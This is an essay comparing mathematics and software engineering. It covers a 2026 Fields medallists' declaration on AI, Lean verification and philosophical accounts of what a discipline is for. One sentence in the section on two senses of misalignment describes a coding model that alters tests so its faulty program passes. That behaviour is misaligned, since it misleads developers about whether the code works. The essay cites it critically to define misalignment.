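# AI and the purpose of a discipline: mathematics and software engineering compared

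## The 2026 declaration and the argument it makes

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* is a short declaration published on 11 September 2026 by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. They argue that AI companies damage mathematics by using its unsolved problems to test their systems, because the real aim of the subject has always been understanding rather than solving problems.

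The complaint raises a question for every field in which AI now does much of the visible work, which is whether AI's rapid output is what people wanted from the field. Software engineering is a natural comparison because AI has spread through it at least as fast as through mathematics, and its results are just as easy to count. But most people would say that the point of programming is simply a program that works.

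### The declaration and its occasion

The signatories range from Pierre Deligne, who won the medal in 1978, to Yu Deng, who won it in 2026. They include Peter Scholze, Maryna Viazovska and Terence Tao, who posted the text on his blog. Tao's name stood out because he had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months before, as Howlett recalled in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. The text came out of about a week of discussion, and Tao regretted that there had been no time for the wider consultation behind the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a June statement that the International Mathematical Union endorsed. Anyone could add a signature. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A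 Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that more than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September.

The reason for the hurry was OpenAI's announcement on 8 September that its AI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is to determine whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard a rumour on 1 September that others had resolved two of these problems, and then set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. A group of about 10,000 agents, AI programs that worked in parallel and sent one another messages, had the solution on 5 September.

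The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival AI company, who had used AI to settle several related problems. They announced their results earlier than planned when word leaked, and Buckmaster apologised for one of the three papers, calling it "AI slop", as Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Both teams relied heavily on a method that two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed without AI. Haste and disputed credit both appear in the medallists' text three days later.

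The medallists argue that famous problems used to be valuable because anyone who solved one had almost certainly found new ideas on the way. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas until, ideally, a student could learn them from a textbook. Supervisors also gave students problems to build their skills. Solving problems is therefore, the medallists write, "only a tool and proxy" for "the primary goal of conceptual understanding and insight". A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. The signatories fear that if companies pursue the proxy for its own sake, the "mass production" of true-or-false verdicts could destroy the conditions that produce new ideas. Their narrower complaints are that solvers often announce results before anyone has written them up properly, isolated what is new in them or cited the earlier work, and that an idea never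 becomes a living part of mathematics unless mathematicians take it up and develop it.

Despite their alarm, the signatories do not call for a ban or a pause, and they propose no specific rules for companies, journals or universities. They grant that AI could speed up genuine mathematical study, expect their profession to adapt, and think the outcome depends largely on "the decisions of the humans in control of this new technology". They call for urgent action from mathematicians, AI companies and society at large, but do not tell any of them what to do. Doğan, who agrees that mathematics is about understanding, found this the most disappointing part. He points out that universities and journals have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they produce, and that 25 Fields medallists had a rare chance to press for a change.

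### Theorems, code and how people check them

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that people have reason to believe but nobody has proved. A proof derives a statement by logical steps from assumptions and earlier results, and a proved statement is called a theorem. Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers thin out among larger numbers, in 1859 (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). It remained a conjecture until November 2026, when Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's model Claude.

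Mathematicians traditionally write a proof as prose for other experts, who read it and decide whether it convinces them. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that in practice a computer does the checking, and this is called formal verification. Engineers can verify a program in the same way, by proving that it meets a precise specification. Mathematicians most often use the language Lean for formal verification. A large part of its appeal is Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that others have already verified, as Taylor explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026).

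What a check in Lean involves is easiest to see from a case. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean code, with no conventional paper in English, as Williams noted in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). Volunteers certified it within about a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the four things they had to establish, using criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

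- The Lean version of the hypothesis really is the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts had vetted this statement when it went into Mathlib.
- The code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people repeated this on their own machines.
- The theorem at the end of the code is the vetted statement and not a similar-looking one. Two independent tools compared them.
- Every step is valid. Lean's own core program confirmed this, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

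Only the first of these requires mathematical judgment, and that judgment is only about the theorem's statement. A person can complete the procedure and learn that the theorem is true without learning why. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certificate by saying they looked forward to the work that would explain the proof's new ideas.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which developers use to compare AI systems. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had saturated the test, scoring too high for it to distinguish between them. Famous open problems attract companies partly because ordinary tests become too easy in this way. Although an open problem has no known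 solution to score against, Lean can check a proposed proof.

In software, the usual units are the code change and the release, both of which are easy to count. Programmers propose changes to a shared program by submitting a pull request, which colleagues can review before anyone merges it into the main code. A release is a version of the program that the team makes available to users, and it may contain one code change or hundreds.

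By December 2026, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis and resolved the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI had also released 722 mathematics papers in a single batch, about 45% of them with Lean code, by Xena's count. In software, 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly in mid-2026, and 68% used them daily, according to the survey in JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026). As of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's products, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

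### Two senses of misalignment

AI safety researchers usually call a model misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A coding model that alters the tests so that its faulty program passes is misaligned in this sense. The fault is in the model's behaviour, and the remedy is to train or supervise the model better.

The medallists are describing a conflict between what people use AI to maximise in a field and what the field is for. "Goal misalignment" is a convenient name for it. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did what OpenAI asked of them, and a model that followed its instructions more faithfully would not have answered their objection.

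The text contains two versions of the idea. In the first, the goals of AI companies conflict with those of mathematicians. Doğan takes this to be the thesis and replies, in effect, that the conflict is unsurprising because commercial companies have commercial aims. In the second, the medallists describe a misalignment between the outcome of using AI and "its initial purpose", which can arise without a company being involved. For example, a doctoral student creates this mismatch if she has a model prove the theorem in her thesis and learns nothing from it. Doğan's reply does not address that case. The second version is also more useful for a comparison with software, where the companies that sell AI and the programmers who use it often want the same thing.

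### The argument in five premises

The medallists' informal case can be written as a formal argument with five premises and a conclusion, here extended to software. "Output" means any visible, countable result of work, such as a proof, a paper, a code change or a release.

1. A field has a purpose that is distinct from its outputs.
2. People rewarded the outputs because these indicated that the work was serving the purpose.
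3. Companies optimise AI for outputs.
4. Strong optimisation for an output breaks the link between the output and the purpose.
5. In software the output lies closer to the purpose than it does in mathematics, so the break costs less.

*Conclusion:* people must measure success differently in the two fields.

The medallists assert the first premise for mathematics without arguing for it, and several of their critics do not dispute it. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, rejects most of the declaration in his reply for Proofs and Prompts but agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who did not sign, is an exception. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he holds that mathematicians can legitimately differ over whether understanding is the end and problem-solving the means, or the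 reverse.

The claim about rewards is historical. As long as nobody could prove a hard theorem without first having the ideas, a proof was good evidence of ideas, and a prize for the proof in effect rewarded them. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, two months before the declaration, Tao said that mathematicians used to rely on outcomes alone, and that "this worked until we figured out a way to automate outcomes without process", as quoted in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). The facts that Doğan brings up complicate this account. If departments count papers and citations, and hire postdocs by the length of their publication lists, then rewards had drifted towards output for its own sake well before any machine could prove a theorem. That does not refute the premise, but it suggests that the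 link between rewards and ideas was already rather weak, and that AI companies inherited the habit of measuring success by output from mathematicians.

The Navier–Stokes episode is decent evidence for the claim that companies optimise AI for outputs, but only as regards how one company chose its target. OpenAI says it released the proof "to report on the substantial progress of our AI models". According to Live Science, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the rival team's work, "We were curious if ours could do it too". Neither remark mentions what mathematicians might learn about fluids. Still, OpenAI published a written account of the proof alongside the Lean code, and it describes helping scientists as a major goal of its work. The claim also covers training as well as use, and the episode provides little evidence about how the model was trained.

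The fourth premise resembles Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. On a weak reading, a solved problem may no longer show that somebody has understood something. On a strong reading, the flood of solutions also does harm, because it uses up problems that people would have learned from and leaves behind results that nobody has time to absorb. The medallists need the strong reading when they call the companies' efforts detrimental, though they hedge it with "may" and "could". Nguyen objects to the strong reading. He argues that mathematicians have always built on theorems they had not fully understood, and that a community can interpret a machine's proof much as it interprets a difficult human one. He may be right, but his objection doesn't affect the weak reading, which is all that the conclusion requires. A count that no longer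 indicates understanding is a bad measure of success in mathematics whether or not the counting does any harm.

Only premise 5 separates mathematics from software, and it does not come from the declaration. The medallists describe "a general threat to intellectual work" and expect other scientific and creative professions to face the same trouble. They write that in many fields, people who trained for years gained more than "a final answer or product", because they also came to understand their subject better and learned to ask their own questions. They make no exception for programmers, whose training fits this description about as well as a mathematician's does. A reader could therefore accept every sentence of the declaration, reject premise 5, and conclude that the amount of code produced is as poor a measure of success as the number of theorems proved.

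Premise 5 is intuitive when applied to working programs. Someone who pays a bill through a banking app benefits from the program without knowing anything about the code, whereas a proof that nobody understands gives mathematicians one bare fact. But the figures that circulate mostly measure code. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much of it per quarter as they did in 2024, according to The Next Web, and that figure doesn't show whether customers got anything close to eight times the benefit. Programs also differ from theorems in that somebody has to keep changing them, often for years, and this is hard to do well if no one on the team knows how the program works. A defense of premise 5 would therefore have to show that the outputs people count in software track what users get from it, and that users keep getting it when programmers understand their programs less.

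## What it means for a discipline to have a purpose

The argument's first premise is that a field has a purpose distinct from its outputs. Few people would object to this, at least for mathematics. But "purpose" can mean two things, and the case against AI is much stronger under one meaning than the other.

### Final and instrumental value

Something has instrumental value if it is worth wanting for what it brings, and final value if it is worth wanting for itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) connects the two through a chain of reasons. For example, helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs are satisfied, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. The chain must eventually end at something that "just is" good, and everything earlier in the chain gets its value from there.

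For most software, the chain of reasons for valuing it soon leads outside the field. A program that sends invoices is good because it gets the firm paid, which is good because the staff can pay their rent. Many mathematicians would stop much sooner with a theorem, at the understanding it gives them, which they would say is worth having whether or not anyone ever uses the theorem.

Philosophers often call final value "intrinsic", which causes some confusion between two questions that Korsgaard (1983) separates in *Two distinctions in goodness*. One is whether we value a thing as an end or as a means. The other is whether its goodness comes from its own properties or from its relations to other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen may be valuable for its own sake, but only because of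 what Lincoln did with it. A proof could likewise matter for its own sake partly because of who found it and how.

Someone who speaks of the "intrinsic purpose" of mathematics may therefore mean either its final aim, pursued for no further purpose, or a good that people can get only by doing mathematics. The difference matters because there may be several ways to reach a final aim. If the aim is for people to understand prime numbers, a model that explained them well would serve it, possibly better than most mathematicians do. But a model can't give people a good that consists in working through a problem themselves. The medallists' phrase "conceptual understanding and insight" fits both meanings.

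### MacIntyre on practices

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) gives the best-known account of goods that people can get only by taking part in an activity. *The Nature of the Virtues*, an excerpt from the book, defines a practice as a complex, cooperative and socially established activity with its own standards of excellence. By trying to meet those standards, people obtain goods internal to the activity, and over time they extend both their abilities and their idea of what the activity is for. Chess, farming, architecture and physics are practices in this sense, but tic-tac-toe, planting turnips and bricklaying are not.

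MacIntyre's main example is a clever seven-year-old who doesn't want to learn chess but badly wants candy. An adult offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy for each weekly game and another 50 cents' worth for a win. As long as candy is the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if cheating will work. MacIntyre hopes that the child will in time come to care about what chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination. A child who cheats after that defeats only himself or herself.

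Candy is an external good, as money and status are for adults. People can always get such goods in other ways, and typically the more one person has, the less remains for everyone else. People can get internal goods only by playing chess or a very similar game, and only those with experience of playing can recognise them. When somebody achieves them, the whole community gains, as painters did when Turner transformed the seascape.

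The University of Edinburgh's *Missing the point?* (2026) applies MacIntyre's example of the cheating child to students who use AI uncritically. Such a student may still get the degree, but loses the intellectual formation that was the point of studying. The example fits a doctoral student who has a model prove the theorem in her thesis. It fits the AI companies much less well, because the child cheats at a game he or she has agreed to play, whereas OpenAI deceived nobody about what had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The company wanted external goods, which MacIntyre insists really are goods. His account explains what the student loses better than it shows that the company did anything wrong.

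It also complicates the first premise. MacIntyre finds two kinds of internal good in portrait painting: the life of a painter and excellence in the work, which includes the portraits themselves. By the same reasoning, a beautiful proof is one of the things mathematics is for, and not merely a sign of understanding. So a distinction between purpose and output can count the number of proofs as output, but not the excellence of a particular proof.

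Critics have long complained that MacIntyre doesn't clearly separate practices from mere skills. He counts architecture as a practice and bricklaying as a skill, and programming can resemble either. His defenders accept that the boundary is blurred but reply that a concept can be useful without a sharp one.

A more serious objection concerns work that exists to supply other people with something. If a new method greatly increased the harvest but made farming less satisfying, a good farmer would probably adopt it. By contrast, nobody would want machines to take over chess entirely, however well they played. Some critics conclude that we should judge productive activities by the social purposes they serve rather than by their internal goods. This is close to premise 5, the claim that the output is closer to the purpose in software than in mathematics. The contrast holds if programming is like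 farming and mathematics is like chess. But engineers and physicists depend on mathematics, so the comparison with chess is at best partial.

Annette Baier raises a different problem in *Civilizing Practices* (1984), arguing that MacIntyre neglects how a practice distributes power. He does discuss money and status, which he calls external goods. In MacIntyre's account, institutions such as universities and laboratories have to pursue these goods to keep a practice alive, but their acquisitiveness always threatens it. Hiring mathematicians by the length of their publication lists is an example of this threat. But this account leaves open who within the practice sets its standards.

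### What people value in how a thing was made

MacIntyre explains why taking part in an activity might matter, but he gives little help with a particular proof or program that a machine could have produced. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026) start from such artifacts in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*. By "decoupling" they mean that AI produces a text without the human activity it used to require, which separates the text from whatever people valued in that activity. They count formal languages as text, including both code and Lean proofs.

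Their opening example is the autopen, an older machine that reproduces a signature from a template. In 2022, fans who had paid $599 for copies of a Bob Dylan book sold as hand-signed compared photographs online and found that the signatures were identical. Dylan had used an autopen, and the publisher offered refunds. The machine's version probably looked more like Dylan's usual signature than a hurried scribble would have, but the fans had paid for something Dylan had done himself.

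Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour distinguish three functions that the making of a text can serve:

- *Evidence.* The text reveals something about its maker that is otherwise hard to observe. A carefully tailored email suggests real interest because someone without that interest would seldom take the trouble. AI makes the email cheap for everyone, so it reveals less.
- *Formation.* The work develops the maker's abilities or forces the maker to think. Teachers assign essays partly for this reason, and a judge who must give written reasons may deliberate more carefully.
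- *Constitution.* The way the text came about is part of what it is. The same words are a valid will if the right person signs them under the right procedure, and otherwise they are just words.

The output-only view conflicts with all of these. On this view, the process matters only to the extent that it improves the result, so nobody loses anything if a model can produce an equally good text.

The constitutive function is the hardest to grasp, and the philosopher Gwen Bradford's work on achievement helps explain it. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes an achievement as "a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product". The process and the product are both part of the achievement, so if two authors write equally good books, the one who overcame greater difficulty has achieved more. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that "competently"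 implies an agent. A person who merely receives a finished proof has therefore not achieved it.

Bradford admits that it is strange for difficulty to make anything valuable, since people mostly try to avoid it. Her answer draws on perfectionism, the view that it is good in itself to exercise the capacities characteristic of human beings. She counts the will among these, and hard tasks exercise it. Some critics object that if one of two equally able mathematicians happens to find a proof quickly while the other struggles for years, it seems odd to call the quick proof a lesser achievement. If the critics are right, skill matters rather than effort, but a mathematician who leaves the whole proof to a model uses little of either.

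Some kinds of help spoil an achievement, but others do not. The philosopher Bernard Suits observed that a mountaineer who uses ropes has still climbed the mountain, while someone who arrives by helicopter has not. Suits defined playing a game as the "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", in the short version that Reiland quotes in *Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude*. He imagined Edmund Hillary reaching the top of Everest and meeting a man who had come up the other side by escalator. If Hillary had known about the escalator, he would have had to rule out using it or choose a mountain without one.

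Mathematicians who care above all about making discoveries themselves now face Hillary's choice. They can decline to use AI, or look for problems that it can't solve. If they decline, the difficulty of their work becomes partly voluntary, and mathematics becomes more like a game in Suits's sense. That may be a good way to spend a life, but it is hard to believe that it was all mathematicians wanted, since most of them also want to know the answers.

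Two examples make the four readings easier to compare. Suppose a doctoral student proves a theorem about prime numbers, and a junior programmer writes a program that assigns nurses to hospital shifts.

| What people value | The proof | The program |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the maker | Examiners conclude that the student can do research | A manager concludes that the programmer can handle a larger system |
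| Formation of the maker | The student learns new techniques and why the obvious approaches fail | The programmer learns how the hospital's rules interact and how to change the code |
| The making as part of the thing | The theorem is the student's own discovery | The program is the programmer's own work |
| Output only | The theorem is true and others can build on it | Every shift has enough nurses |

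Now suppose a model had produced both. On the output-only reading, nothing is missing if the proof is correct and the program works. Both cases provide less evidence and formation, and the loss isn't obviously greater in mathematics. The clearest difference is in the constitutive row. A discovery that the student did not make is a different kind of thing for her and her examiners, but the nurses have no reason to care who wrote the program. Premise 5 therefore has to be a claim about how much weight each function has, since mathematics isn't the only discipline with a process worth valuing.

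These losses also affect different people at different times. According to Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour, evaluators notice the loss of evidence almost at once, and it affects them even when a particular author used no AI, because they can no longer be sure. Lost formation mainly hurts beginners and can take years to show, for example when a field runs short of people who can referee papers or spot mistakes. A constitutive loss may stay hidden until someone learns how the thing was made, as with Dylan's books.

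Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour accept that expectations about how people work may reasonably change again. The old way of working already involved tools such as search engines. They argue that anyone who claims a loss has to explain why the displaced activity is still essential once an automated alternative exists. It is fair to ask this of the medallists, who describe what problem-solving used to do for mathematicians but say little about which of those things only problem-solving could do.

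### When a shortcut separates the functions

Despite its age, mathematics never settled what it was for. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour suggest, plausibly, that it didn't need to. They borrow the term "boundary object" from sociology for something that different groups can all rely on without agreeing about why it is valuable. An essay, for example, can satisfy both a teacher who wants students to learn and an examiner who wants to rank them. The disagreement stays harmless until a shortcut provides the text without the work. A replacement for the essay that suits one of them may then be useless to the other. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour call the separation of the text from the process first-order decoupling, and the separation of the purposes that the process used to serve together second-order decoupling.

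One of their cases is Barack Obama's use of an autopen to sign legislation while he was abroad in 2011. A machine can write the signature if it only confirms that the president has made a decision, but not if the president's own act of signing is part of how a bill becomes law. The White House relied on a 2005 legal opinion that the president could delegate the writing but not the decision. Nobody needed to distinguish the writing from the decision while presidents signed by hand.

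A similar problem arose in 2017, when a public consultation on internet regulation in the United States received millions of automated comments, many in the names of citizens who hadn't written them. This was mostly a nuisance to officials who wanted information and arguments. But it also meant that a comment no longer showed that a citizen had cared enough to write.

Mathematics fits the pattern well. Gowers allows for disagreement over whether the goal is understanding or solving problems. That disagreement did little harm while theorems came only from people who had found the ideas, because both camps could read the same journals and admire the same prizewinners. Tao has made a similar point about mathematical goals that used to advance together. The doctoral thesis, too, was at once evidence of ability, a form of training and an achievement in its own right. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour discuss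 a proposal to award the degree for demonstrated expertise even if AI had produced the results. To assess that proposal, a department has to decide how much it mattered that the results were the student's own.

The same thing can happen in software, where programmers who review one another's code catch mistakes and also learn how the rest of the program works. A team that hands its reviews to a model may still catch mistakes but stop learning about the program, and only then discover that its members never agreed on which of these the reviews were for.

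Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour chose their cases to illustrate the idea, so the cases don't show how often a shortcut leads to an open argument. People can also adopt a shortcut without asking what the old way was for.

### Who decides what a field is for

One answer is that practitioners decide what their discipline is for. MacIntyre partly supports this, since he thinks people without experience of a practice are "incompetent thereby as judges of internal goods". On that view the medallists are about as well qualified to judge mathematics as anyone could be, and an executive who has never proved a theorem is unqualified. But experience doesn't produce agreement, since Gowers is as well qualified as the signatories and didn't join them. Recognising a good is also different from deciding how much other people should give up for it. Programmers may be the best judges of elegant code, but that doesn't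 mean a hospital should wait an extra year for its program so that the code can be elegant.

Baier's concern about power also applies here. Twenty-five prizewinners may want different things from mathematics than a postdoctoral researcher looking for a job. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour observe that Fields medallists can make themselves heard, while people who bear similar losses elsewhere may have less influence. They want those people to have a real say in what happens to a practice.

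The people who pay for a field and use its results also have a claim to decide what it is for. If they decide, software is for whatever its users need, and mathematics is mainly for producing trained people and results that science and industry can apply. This would stop a profession from defining its purpose to suit itself. But users mostly see outputs, and may not notice that understanding has declined until they need it. Letting them decide would also make a field's purpose depend on who is paying. If AI companies became the largest funders of mathematics, its purpose would become testing AI, which the medallists reject.

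A third possibility is to look at the field's history. The medallists do this when they explain why famous problems used to be valuable. But MacIntyre, who gives history a central place in his account, writes that practices "never have a goal or goals fixed for all time". Medieval painters of saints did not ask whether the painted face resembled the real one. Some fifteenth-century painters pursued that resemblance, and Rembrandt later combined it with the older aim. Someone defending the medieval purpose would have described the past correctly but misjudged where painting was going. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American philosopher John Dewey doubted fixed ends more generally, because what is an end in one situation becomes a means in another. Mathematicians can learn from history what they stand to lose, but it can't show that the subject must keep its present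 aim. Nor does it show that every change is an improvement, since MacIntyre allows that practices also decline.

Each group probably has authority over a different question. Practitioners can best judge what doing the work gives them and what good work looks like, while users can best judge whether the results help them. Neither group alone can settle how far one should give way to the other, which is not a technical question that expertise in mathematics or programming could answer.

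One could also object that the whole discussion rests on a mistake, because only people have purposes. Some people do mathematics for pleasure, others for a salary or to build better aircraft, and on this view "the purpose of mathematics" is just a grand name for what the speaker likes about it.

The objection is right that purposes come from people, but the argument doesn't need a purpose that exists independently of them. A hospital has no wants either, yet one that keeps healthy patients in order to fill its beds is failing at what people built it to do. Similarly, the first premise can be that people have good reasons to value a field for something other than the outputs they count. This is true of both mathematics and software, since hospital managers who order scheduling software want enough nurses on every shift and have no use for code as such.

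If a field's purposes belong to people, it will usually have several, and a claim that one of them comes first needs an argument. The medallists can't simply refer to "the primary goal" without one. On this view, goal misalignment is still real, but it is a conflict between people who want different things from the same activity. If a doctoral student hopes to solve an open problem for her thesis and a company wants to solve it first to test its model, they can't both succeed.

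## What mathematics is for

The medallists' view that understanding is the primary goal of mathematics was already common among mathematicians. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, describes it in *If math is more than proof* (2026) as "echoing throughout the mathematics community". Its popularity does not show that it is correct. The best-known argument for it is more than thirty years old and comes from William Thurston, an American geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982.

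### Thurston's argument

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston asks how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He chooses this over the more obvious question of how they prove theorems, which assumes that progress consists of proving theorems. In what he calls the popular model, mathematicians begin with basic structures and axioms, state important questions about them, and look for a chain of deductions that leads to an answer. He objects that this model doesn't explain where the questions come from and ignores how people think. By his measure, mathematicians succeed if their work "enables *people* to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics".

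Thurston's main evidence is the reception of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to a long but finite list of configurations and checking them by computer. The proof was controversial, but Thurston thinks few mathematicians seriously doubted the result. He attributes the controversy to "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof", in addition to knowing that the theorem was true.

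Thurston cites no survey to support this, and in 1976 distrust of the computer would have been hard to tell apart from disappointment with the proof. The recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a better test because there was little room for doubt once Lean had checked it. The people who certified it still looked forward to an explanation of its ideas, which fits Thurston's interpretation.

He also gives a more everyday example. People new to computers may print out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then find they have no use for the list. Thurston says they thought they wanted answers but really wanted understanding.

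Thurston had a personal stake in the question. He was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) recalls that he had announced a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces without ever fully publishing the proof, and notes how often people forget this background. Jaffe and Quinn's *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* praised his essay but complained that he had avoided what they saw as a key issue, whether readers could rely on the published record.

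In 1994 reliability was hard to get without understanding, since experts trusted a proof mainly because they had thought it through. Thurston considered formal proofs out of reach then and mostly irrelevant, though he expected computers to help with them before long. Lean now provides reliability without understanding, which largely answers Jaffe and Quinn's concern about reliability but does very little to address Thurston's concern about understanding.

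### What someone who understands a proof can do

Thurston admits that understanding is hard to define. The logician and philosopher Jeremy Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, proposes that it consists of abilities. Someone who knows only that a theorem is true can state it and use it in another argument. Understanding the proof also involves being able to justify each step, explain its purpose, reconstruct the argument from its plan, and find similar proofs of related results.

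Checking every line of a proof isn't enough to understand it. Avigad quotes the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who observed that nearly everyone also wants to know why the steps come in one order rather than another. As long as the order seems arbitrary, they don't feel that they have understood the proof.

A small theorem illustrates the difference. Take any whole number *n*, cube it and subtract *n*. The result is always a multiple of 6. One way to prove this is to check cases. Dividing *n* by 6 leaves a remainder between 0 and 5, and whether *n*³ − *n* is a multiple of 6 depends only on that remainder, so six calculations are enough:

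| Remainder *r* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r*³ − *r* | 0 | 0 | 6 | 24 | 60 | 120 |

Every number in the second row is a multiple of 6, so the theorem is true, but for all the table tells us it might be a coincidence. The other proof begins by rewriting the expression:

*n*³ − *n* = (*n* − 1) × *n* × (*n* + 1)

The right-hand side is the product of three consecutive whole numbers. At least one of them is even and one is a multiple of 3, so the product is a multiple of 6.

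Both proofs are short and complete, and Lean would accept either, but a person can do more with the second. She can work out that the product of four consecutive numbers is always a multiple of 24, because two of them are even, one of those is a multiple of 4, and at least one of the four is a multiple of 3. She can also see that *n*³ − *n* is a multiple of 24 whenever *n* is odd, since the numbers on either side of *n* are then both even and one of them is a multiple of 4. The table hints at this, since its entries for 1, 3 and 5 are 0, 24 and 120, but it gives no reason to think that the pattern continues. Appel and Haken's computation resembles a vastly larger version of the table, although reducing the problem to a finite list took real ideas.

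Even a proof that doesn't go case by case can be unenlightening. Avigad's example is the fact that if two numbers are each the sum of two squares, then so is their product. For instance, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 8² + 1². A few lines of school algebra prove this but leave it mysterious. A second proof uses complex numbers, which include a square root of −1, and makes the result almost obvious. Avigad writes that this proof gives even seasoned experts a warm feeling. It won't help a reader who doesn't know complex numbers, so whether a proof explains anything depends partly on the reader.

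Thinking of understanding as ability helps explain why mathematicians publish new proofs of theorems that nobody doubts. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Sergiu Klainerman (2026) describes a proof about the stability of black holes, partly his own work, that runs to well over 2,000 pages. The proof already shows that the theorem is true, but he can think of no more important goal than finding a shorter and more conceptual one.

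Klainerman also gives a historical example. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and the taking of roots solves polynomial equations of degree five or higher. Évariste Galois later explained why, by studying the symmetries among an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra.

This is strong evidence that mathematicians want more than to know whether statements are true, but weaker evidence that understanding is their final aim, because someone could want Galois's ideas mainly because they help solve further problems.

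### Solving problems as an end in itself

In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, an essay he wrote about 25 years ago, Gowers asks readers to compare the statement that the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better with the statement that the point of understanding mathematics is to get better at solving problems. He expects most mathematicians to see some truth in both but to feel more strongly about one. Michael Atiyah told an interviewer in 1984 that he had never started out with a particular goal "except the goal of understanding mathematics". Paul Erdős, by contrast, left an enormous number of problems and solutions but much less theory.

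Gowers defends the problem-solvers, especially those in combinatorics, which is roughly the study of finite arrangements. Critics regard the subject as a collection of unrelated puzzles. He replies that it does have organising ideas, but that they seldom take the form of theorems, and he illustrates this with a result by Erdős.

Any group of six people includes three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. For any number *k*, *R*(*k*) is the size of the smallest group that must include *k* mutual acquaintances or *k* mutual strangers. Erdős proved that *R*(*k*) is at least 2^(*k*/2) without constructing a group that has neither. In effect, he tossed a coin for each pair of people to decide whether they knew each other, then calculated the average number of sets of *k* mutual acquaintances or *k* mutual strangers. In a group of 2^(*k*/2) people the average is less than one,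 so at least one pattern of acquaintance must contain no such set.

According to Gowers, this result is famous for teaching mathematicians that a random choice is often a good way to find something that is hard to build deliberately, rather than for being difficult, having many applications or settling an old question. Problems that had looked impossible became almost trivial to anyone who knew this technique.

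So even in a subject devoted to problems, the lasting result was an idea. Gowers values such ideas because they increase a mathematician's power, which is close to what Avigad means by understanding. The two temperaments want much the same thing from a good proof but differ about what it is ultimately for. This difference matters more now that machines can solve problems. A mathematician who solves problems in order to understand can still get what she wants by studying a machine's solution, but one who seeks understanding in order to solve problems has less reason to study it if the machine will solve the next problem too.

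Gowers gives this spectrum of attitudes as perhaps his main reason for not signing the declaration, although he agreed with much of it and accepts that mathematics faces a crisis. He worried that people could read it as endorsing one end of the spectrum, and he didn't want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament was "wrong". In the earlier essay, he observed that theory-building subjects were more fashionable, and that people in them often saw their own work as the core of mathematics and combinatorics as peripheral. A statement about the primary goal of mathematics could easily reinforce that ranking.

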